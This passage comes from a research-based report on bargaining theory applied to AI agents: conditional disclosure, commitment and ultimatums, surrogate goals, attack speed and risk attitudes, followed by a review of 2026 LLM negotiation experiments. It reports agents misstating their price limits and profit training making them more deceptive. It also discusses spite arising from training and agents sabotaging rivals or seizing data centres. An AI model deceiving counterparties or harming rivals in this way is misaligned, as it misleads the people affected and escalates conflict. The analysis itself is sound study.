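An imperfect test can be better for responders than a perfect one. Suppose the two types are equally likely and the responder agrees, before it knows its own type, to a test that every strong agent and just under two thirds of weak agents pass. After a pass, the chance that the responder is weak is just under 40 percent, so the proposer makes the safe demand. Only weak responders fail, so after a failure the proposer demands 800 and the responder accepts. There is no conflict, and the responder averages about 450 units instead of 350, while the proposer still averages about 550. With a perfect test, the proposer would average 650 and the responder 350. *From Design to Disclosure* shows that, under assumptions that include continuity, voluntary disclosure can produce virtually the same payoffs as tests designed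 in advance. Because of the continuity assumption, the result may not apply to this two-type example.

### Disclosure in return for a promise

A strong responder would have a reason to disclose if the proposer promised it part of the saving from peace. Suppose the proposer promises any responder that proves its type 50 units more than it would expect from a conflict. If the two types are equally likely, the possibilities are:

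| | Chance of conflict | Proposer's average payoff | Strong responder's payoff | Weak responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, nobody discloses | 50% | 550 | 500 | 200 |
| Ultimatum, strong responders disclose | 0% | 650 | 500 | 200 |
| Promise of 50 extra units for disclosure | 0% | 600 | 550 | 250 |

The promise leaves everyone better off than the gamble does. But it has to be binding, because once the proposer has seen the proof, it would rather offer a strong responder 500 units than 550.

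DiGiovanni and Clifton consider a case in which a country that proves its strength also exposes a weakness. Its army is either strong or weak, and the country has a vulnerable point in one of two places. Inspectors who assess the army will also learn where that point is. An AI agent could have the same problem if proving its strength meant sharing its whole neural network.

Suppose the responder in the computing example has a security flaw in one of two places. If the proposer exploits the flaw, it gains 30 units and the responder loses 80, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 50. Without knowing where the flaw is, the proposer would lose 10 units on average by attacking, so it doesn't attack. If an inspection revealed the location, the proposer would attack, and a strong responder would end up with 420 units instead of 500, so that responder now has a clear reason to stay silent.

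The paper's solution is conditional disclosure. Each agent submits a device, such as a program, that reads the other agent's device and then decides how to act and whether to disclose. A strong responder's device might disclose only if the proposer's device commits the proposer to offering 600 units, which matches the responder's chance of winning, and to not exploiting the flaw.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives every type at least as much as it could secure if the other agents did their best to punish it. These include efficient outcomes, so the agents can avoid conflict entirely. Fey and Ramsay's result doesn't apply here because it relies on weak types being able to imitate strong ones, which verified disclosure makes impossible.

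The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but it doesn't show that agents will choose it. The equilibrium also depends on threats. If the responder is 60 percent likely to be weak, a proposer that offers each type a share equal to its chance of winning averages 580 units, while a risky ultimatum would average 600. The proposer accepts the lower average only because the responder's device will refuse every offer from a proposer that submits a different device, and the proposer would expect only 480 units from the resulting conflict.

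Devices that read each other can get stuck in a loop, with each waiting to see whether the other will disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with programs that simulate each other. At each level of simulation there is a small probability, ε, that the programs cooperate without checking, and a shared random signal ensures that they do so together. This makes them slightly exploitable. If the highest possible payoff is u, an agent can gain at most

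u[1/(1 - ε)² - 1]

by using a different program. In the computing example, that is about 20 units if ε is 1 percent and 2 units if it is 0.1 percent. But the simulations are only sure to end when the signal comes up twice in a row, which takes about 10,000 levels on average in the first case and a million in the second.

Sharing code could also reveal the information that an agent wants to protect. The paper suggests that agents put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other fully but report only the decisions of their devices, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else.

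DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency and commitment ability that this requires. An agent would have to show that the code it shared controlled its behaviour. If its commitments were implicit in the parameters of a neural network, another developer's agent might not be able to understand them. Clifton adds that AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can build the devices needed for transparency and commitment, and that an agent might not spend time making itself more transparent if doing so let a rival get ahead.

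### More credible ultimatums

An agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to an ultimatum. People often find it hard to make an ultimatum final, which gives the responder a reason to hold out. An AI proposer might be able to make its ultimatum final by showing the responder that its code makes only one offer and fights if the responder rejects it.

Fey and Kenkel proved that no procedure serves the proposer better than its best ultimatum, so a proposer that can commit to an ultimatum has a strong reason to do so. In the earlier example with five battles, an ultimatum backed by the whole war destroyed five times as much on average as a low offer followed by a better one. A greater ability to commit can therefore preserve the tradeoff and make its consequences worse.

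The responder may also be able to commit itself. If a weak responder commits to refusing any offer below 500 units, and the proposer sees this before making an offer, the proposer has to treat it as strong. Each agent then has a reason to commit itself first.

If two AI negotiators commit to their demands at the same time, they can end up in conflict even when each knows the other's strength. Suppose the two are equally strong, each can insist on at least 450 units or at least 550, and they split anything left over equally. A conflict is worth 400 units to each. Insisting on 550 is better if the other agent is less than 50 percent likely to do the same. If both agents think that chance is 40 percent, both insist on 550 and they fight.

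Clifton calls these incompatible commitments and suggests that agents agree in advance to bargain again if their commitments clash. He also warns that slightly more credible commitments could increase the total damage from conflict, because agents might make more threats. The modelling he cites for this is unpublished, so it is hard to assess. It was done at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he and DiGiovanni worked.

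Another proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Its designers would make it treat a threat to do something harmless (simulating clouds, in Clifton's example) as if it were a threat against something its overseers care about. An opponent could still gamble on the AI giving in, but if the AI refused, the opponent would carry out a threat that did little real damage.

### Fast offers and fast attacks

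AI agents could exchange offers much faster than governments. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance each day of being replaced by its owner. If the agents exchange offers every second, a responder that waits for the next offer has less than a 0.001 percent chance of being replaced before it arrives. A strong responder would then rarely have to fight because of impatience, which makes the peaceful equilibria that Leventoğlu and Tarar describe easier to sustain.

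But attacks may also be faster. Suppose a strong responder expects 500 units if it fights now and 600 if it waits for the next offer. If there is a chance k that the proposer will attack first and leave it with nothing, waiting is worth 600(1 - k). The responder should fight immediately if k is more than one sixth.

The value of k depends on how fast the agents can attack compared with how fast they can negotiate, so speeding up both by the same factor doesn't change it. If the agents can exchange a thousand offers in the time it takes to prepare an attack, k should be small. If an attack takes no longer than an offer, k could easily be above one sixth. The relative speed probably varies between disputes. An agent might sabotage a rival's program in milliseconds, but seizing a data centre would take much longer. Inspections also take time, so proof of strength is little use if an attack can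 come before the inspection is over.

Once a conflict has begun, fast offers shorten it much less when strength is hidden than when only costs are hidden, and Goldstein expects strength to be hard to judge.

Goldstein worries that fast decisions by AI systems would force the humans in charge to decide quickly too and make more mistakes. Hammond and colleagues think that handing decisions to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict, but they expect AI to help by finding settlements that people would miss, monitoring agreements and mediating.

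### Agents that like risk or want to win

Fearon thought it implausible that leaders generally like risk, but the attitudes of AI agents depend on how developers train them.

A proposer's attitude to risk can greatly change when it makes the risky demand. Suppose each agent in the computing example already owns 100 units, enough to cover the losses from a conflict, and the responder cares only about its average outcome. A risk-averse proposer that values its total holdings at their square root makes the risky demand only if the responder is more than about 68 percent likely to be weak. For a risk-seeking proposer that values its holdings at their 1.5th power, the threshold is about 14 percent, roughly as low as when conflict costs three quarters less. A proposer that values its holdings at their square would rather fight a strong responder than accept the safe deal, so those two cannot reach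 an agreement.

Clifton also worries about spite, meaning a preference for harming others. Training could produce it by accident if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, because an agent can raise its relative score by hurting a rival. Suppose the proposer has learned to maximise its lead over the responder. The safe deal gives it a lead of zero, a successful risky demand gives it a lead of 600, and a conflict with a strong responder leaves it 200 behind on average. The proposer then makes the risky demand if the chance that the responder is weak is above 25 percent, instead of 40 percent.

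A developer could make conflict less likely by training its agents to dislike risk. But if the two types of opponent were equally likely, an agent that always made the safe demand would earn on average 50 units less per dispute than one that gambled. Companies competing for computing time might not accept that loss.

### Repeated deals and many copies

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly face the same ratchet effect that discourages weak rebel groups from settling. If two agents will divide another 1,000 units tomorrow, a weak responder that accepts a low offer today reveals its weakness, and might get 200 of those units instead of 500.

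The effect could be stronger for AI agents than for rebel groups. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can run millions of copies of the same system. If other agents know they are dealing with copies, a concession by one copy could lead to worse offers for every copy. A weak agent would then stand to gain much more from fighting than the value of its own deal.

A reputation shared by all copies of an AI system could also make talk more reliable, as Fearon allowed that reputation could for states that deal with each other often. If other agents treated a bluff by one copy as evidence about every copy, the penalty for lying would be larger than it is for a single government. This works only if other agents can tell which system they are dealing with. A developer that could rename or retrain an agent after it was caught bluffing would avoid most of the penalty.

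## How do current AI agents bargain when the other side's limits are hidden?

Current AI agents usually reach a deal when one exists, even if neither side knows the other's limits. Most run on language models, which learn from text and can write messages and submit formal offers. In three large experiments from 2026, the agents missed between 0 and about 6 percent of possible deals. In an ultimatum, a proposer following the risk-return tradeoff would often fail at a higher rate. But the agents in these experiments could exchange several offers, so their high deal rates don't show that they avoid risk.

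### How often agents miss a deal

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a quantity of goods and a payment. The buyer knew whether its demand was high or low, and the seller knew only the probability of each. Each pair had up to ten rounds, and both agents got nothing if they failed to agree.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, both sides named a price at the same time, and they traded if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, and the agents knew enough to work this out.

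Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations for *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). In a third of them, no price suited both sides. An agent that walked away from a possible deal may have reasonably concluded that none existed, which could explain why these agents missed more deals.

| | Models | Hidden information | Negotiations | Possible deals missed | Who gained more |
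|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Nine from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba | The buyer's demand | 2,160 in the main comparison | 1.1% | Sellers with OpenAI's models, buyers with Alibaba's, neither with Google's |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Five from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba | One or both price limits, except in a comparison group | 1,600 | 0 to 2.5% | The side that didn't know the other's limit |
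| Bergemann and colleagues | Five from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek | Both price limits | 15,000, of which 10,000 had a possible deal | About 6% | Sellers, with about 63% of the gains |

A seller that can make only one offer should accept a higher risk of failure than one that can keep negotiating. In the rice example, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00, so both would always accept $2.10. But with only one offer, a seller with a limit of $1.65 should ask for about $2.33, which has a 25 percent chance of refusal. The average risk across all possible sellers is also 25 percent, at least ten times the failure rate that Miceli-Barone and colleagues observed.

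They also found that agents that didn't know the other side's limit got 58 to 70 percent of the gains from trade, and described this as the opposite of what game theory predicts. But the prediction depends on who sets the terms. If the uninformed side made a single, well-chosen offer, it would get about 52 percent of the gains on average and the informed side about 23 percent, with the rest lost to refusals. The uninformed agents in the experiment did better because the informed agents moved towards their demands instead of refusing.

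### Do sellers ask for more when they expect a soft buyer?

In 1,080 extra negotiations, Liang and Xu told the seller that the buyer had either a 30 or a 70 percent chance of having high demand. They compared the results with 540 negotiations where the chance was 50 percent. A high-demand buyer is the soft type here because it gains more from trade and will pay more to avoid losing the deal.

| Stated chance of a soft buyer | Deals reached | Buyer's share, all models | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba |
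|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.1% | 44.2% | 31.1% | 28.1% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 40.2% | 28.5% | 23.4% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 97.8% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 20.1% | 71.0% |

Sellers got better terms when they thought the buyer was probably soft, as the theory predicts, although Alibaba's Qwen models showed no clear response.

In an ultimatum, the seller's best offer would change suddenly as high demand became more likely. By Liang and Xu's payoff formulas, the best deal creates about $2,160 with a high-demand buyer and $960 with a low-demand one. The seller can earn $960 from either type with an offer that a low-demand buyer would just accept, or try for $2,160 with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, earning nothing if demand is low. The seller should switch to the second offer when the chance of high demand rises above 960/2,160, or about 44 percent.

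Half of the buyers in each group had low demand, whatever chance was stated in the seller's prompt. At stated chances of 50 and 70 percent, sellers that made the risky offer would therefore have lost about half their deals. But nearly all negotiations succeeded, and the terms changed gradually. A seller with ten rounds can start high and come down, so this isn't evidence against the tradeoff.

Final shares also give only indirect evidence about offers, because they depend on both agents. A buyer that knew the seller expected high demand might have conceded more even if the seller's offers stayed the same.

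### Do agents concede more when failure costs more?

A proposer who stands to lose more from a failed deal should be more cautious only if the possible gain from a risky demand doesn't grow as much. Liang and Xu tripled the profit margin on each unit for three OpenAI models, which raised both the loss from a failed deal and what a seller could gain by holding out for a high price. In an ultimatum, the seller's switching point would move only from about 44 to 47 percent, so the division of the gains should barely change.

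The buyer's share barely changed with GPT-5.2, going from 38 to 41 percent. With the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 40 to 67 percent, a jump the risk-return tradeoff doesn't explain, and failed negotiations rose from 9 to 15 percent.

Liang and Xu also varied how much each side lost from delay. Buyers got 71 percent of the gains when the seller was the impatient side and 40 percent when the buyer was. Agents with more to lose from a refusal accepted worse terms, but the splits were much closer to equal than the theoretical benchmarks, which gave buyers 91 and 13 percent.

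*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in a game that is closer to an ultimatum. The seller's cost and the buyer's value can each be anything from 20 to 100, and in the shortest version one agent makes a single offer that the other accepts or rejects. A seller with a cost of 40 should ask for 70, although half of the buyers who could profitably trade with it would refuse. A seller with a cost of 20 loses more from a refusal, so it should ask for only 60.

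Comparing each seller's price with its cost would therefore test whether agents become more generous when they have more to lose. The score Erdogan and colleagues use can't test this, because it rewards equal division. A deal at 70 between a seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer with a value of 80 scores 0.75, and a refusal scores zero, so a low average could come from sensible gambles or from mistakes.

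Their results do show that models differ in whether they exploit a known limit. In the version with six messages, the agent that starts also makes the last offer, so it should take nearly everything if it knows the other's limit. Grok 4.7 came closest to this, and its score fell from 0.71 when agents knew only that a deal existed to 0.17 when they knew each other's exact limits. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains evenly. An agent that would share equally even when it knows its opponent would accept less has no reason to risk losing a deal by demanding more when the opponent's limit is hidden.

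### Gambles, mistakes and habits

Agents can also miss deals when they know everyone's limits. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 95 percent of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, but only 64 percent when they knew everyone's exact limits. For Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97 to 62 percent. With exact limits known, sellers asked for more, and some buyers who could have traded profitably bid too little. These agents already knew the limits, so they were betting on what the others would demand.

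Some failures look more like poor calculation. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One representative proposed one of four plans, which took effect only if all three voted for it. The proposer could see every group's payoff, and two of the plans benefited everyone, but it proposed one of those two in only 6 of 60 games.

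When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, that number rose to 31, about what choosing at random would achieve. In both versions, the voters approved every plan that helped everyone and blocked every plan that hurt someone. The proposer had the information it needed from the start, so it probably failed to use that information rather than deliberately taking a risk.

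Agents also make the opposite mistake and accept deals they should refuse. In Liang and Xu's study, 19 percent of the agreements reached by the weakest group of models left one side with an expected loss, compared with none of those reached by the strongest group. In most of the losing deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. These deals would count as successes in an experiment that measured only the number of agreements.

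Responders are often unreliable in simpler games too. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models that could accept an offer or take a guaranteed alternative. Only one model refused offers exactly when the alternative was better. Another accepted every offer, taking 10 points instead of 40 in all 540 games. A proposer can't learn much about such an opponent's true limit from whether it accepts.

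AI agents, like people, are especially inclined to accept equal splits. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) reports that in games with hidden information and an unknown number of rounds, opponents accepted 83 percent of first offers of exactly half, but only 61 percent of offers of 48 percent. The two kinds of offer came from different agents, which didn't face exactly the same opponents, but the drop in acceptance is large for a two-point difference in the offer. If opponents refuse an offer because it is unequal, a proposer that treats the refusal as evidence of toughness will draw the wrong conclusion.

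Conceding quickly doesn't always produce more deals. As a buyer in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest but got the smallest share of the gains (24 percent) and closed the lowest percentage of possible deals (86 percent). OpenAI's o3 got the largest share in both roles while closing 98 percent of possible deals as a buyer and 96 percent as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit and then conceded quickly. Unlike the gamble that the theory describes, an opening demand like that carries little risk if the agent can reduce it.

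Gemini-2.5-Pro's results look more like the risk-return tradeoff. As a seller, it conceded slowly and got 73 percent of the gains, but its deal rate of 92 percent was the lowest of any seller. We can't tell whether the risk was deliberate, because Bergemann and colleagues' prompts advised every agent to open aggressively and limit its concessions, and the agents may just have followed that advice to different degrees.

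Training can also move agents along the same tradeoff. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two smaller Qwen models to imitate transcripts of another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but lowered their deal rates. They then rewarded the models for their results in negotiations with GPT-4.1, which raised the deal rates again but reduced the share. An agent might therefore demand a lot because it learned to hold out in general, without weighing the odds in that negotiation.

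### Do agents misstate their limits?

Agents with private information often mislead each other, but it doesn't seem to help them much. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, where 2 means withholding information without lying. When only one side knew the other's limit, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which indicates misleading statements more often than plain lies. In one negotiation, a seller whose limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The less informed side was slightly too trusting, yet it still got the better deal on average. GPT-5.2 was also one of the negotiators, so it rated some of its own behaviour.

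In the basic theory, every soft responder claims to be tough. Liang and Xu's soft buyers, those with high demand, imitated low-demand buyers in an average of only 14 percent of turns, according to an automated classification of each turn. They did so least when they were impatient, which is when imitation should help them most according to the theory.

Talk may still help agents agree. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the deal rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 percent. This doesn't contradict Fearon's result on cheap talk, which applies to ultimatums.

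Companies may make their agents less honest by training them to earn more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training agents to make a profit made them better at bargaining but also more deceptive. When they trained a buyer and a seller together, sellers got better terms but the two sides' combined gains fell.

### Competitions, markets and simulated crises

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a much larger collection of negotiations, from an international competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Liang and Xu report that the competition had 286 participants and 182,812 negotiations, and that the study identified the choice of prompt as a central influence on results. The competition is therefore a good source of bargaining strategies, but differences between the agents partly reflect the instructions people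 gave them.

The public data from *GLEE* (2024), a set of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, may be more useful for testing the tradeoff. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses 80,100 of these games, played by 13 models under 1,320 combinations of rules and payoffs. The combinations vary in what agents know and how long they can bargain, so researchers could look for cases that differ only in the proposer's beliefs or costs.

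Other projects aim for realism. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyer and seller agents negotiate over real consumer products. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a whole market, in which agents also have to find each other before they trade. In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude agents trade real belongings on behalf of about seventy people. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to Erdogan and colleagues. That count doesn't show how many possible deals the agents missed, or whether they missed any because they took a deliberate risk.

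Researchers, including Kenneth Payne in 2026, have also put language models in charge of countries in simulated military crises. Escalation in these games doesn't test how agents make offers. An agent that mobilises troops or threatens an attack hasn't proposed a division its opponent could accept, and the opponent may have no fixed minimum it would accept. Without both an offer and a fixed minimum, we can't tell whether the agent risked war for better terms, misread its opponent or acted out the role in its prompt.

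### An experiment that would test the tradeoff

None of these studies varies a proposer's belief and reports what it then demands when a refusal is final. A simple experiment could do this with the earlier example of unknown resolve, using a prize of 1,000 points. Each side has an even chance of winning a conflict, which takes 100 points from the proposer, 100 from a tough responder and 400 from a soft one. The proposer knows these numbers and the probability that the responder is soft, which the experimenter varies from 10 to 90 percent. The responder is a program that accepts any offer at least as good as conflict, so resentment and miscalculation can't affect its answer.

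The proposer should switch to the risky demand once a soft responder is likely enough, and changing the payoffs would help to show why an agent makes its demands:

| Version | Safe demand | Risky demand | Predicted switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| Conflict costs the proposer 300 instead of 100 | 600 | 900 | 57% |
| The proposer's chance of winning is 30% instead of 50% | 400 | 700 | 40% |
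| Hidden strength: the proposer wins 70% or 40% of conflicts, and each side loses 100 | 500 | 800 | 40% |

The second version tests whether agents become more cautious when they would lose more from failure. If there is a 50 percent chance that the responder is soft, the proposer should demand 900 in the basic game but only 600 in the second version. An agent that makes the same demand in both isn't responding to the larger loss.

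In the third version, an agent that always splits the prize equally would demand 500 points. This is a poor choice whatever the agent believes about the responder, because a tough responder would refuse and a soft one would have accepted a demand for 700.

The fourth version tests whether the agent understands that it would learn about its chances from a refusal. As in the earlier example of unknown strength, an agent that ignored this would switch at about 28 percent instead of 40 percent. At 34 percent, it would make the risky demand here but the safe one in the basic game.

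The experimenter should also tell some proposers which type they face. If an agent demands only 600 from a responder it knows is soft, it is being generous rather than cautious. The experimenter could show other proposers the average payoff from each demand. If their choices then move towards the prediction, the original departure from it was probably due to miscalculation. All the prompts should state the goal without recommending tactics, and the experimenter should try several wordings.

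A longer version could let the agents exchange several offers. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) shows how to do this with a simulated opponent that accepts, rejects or counters offers with known probabilities. The experimenter can then calculate what a rational agent should believe after each reply and compare that with the agent's next offer.

Even a good bargainer may not switch at exactly 40 percent, because the two demands earn nearly the same near that point. The experimenter should therefore run each case many times and measure how far the switching point moves between versions. An agent that dislikes risk might switch at 50 percent in the basic game, but it should still switch later when conflict reduces its payoff more.
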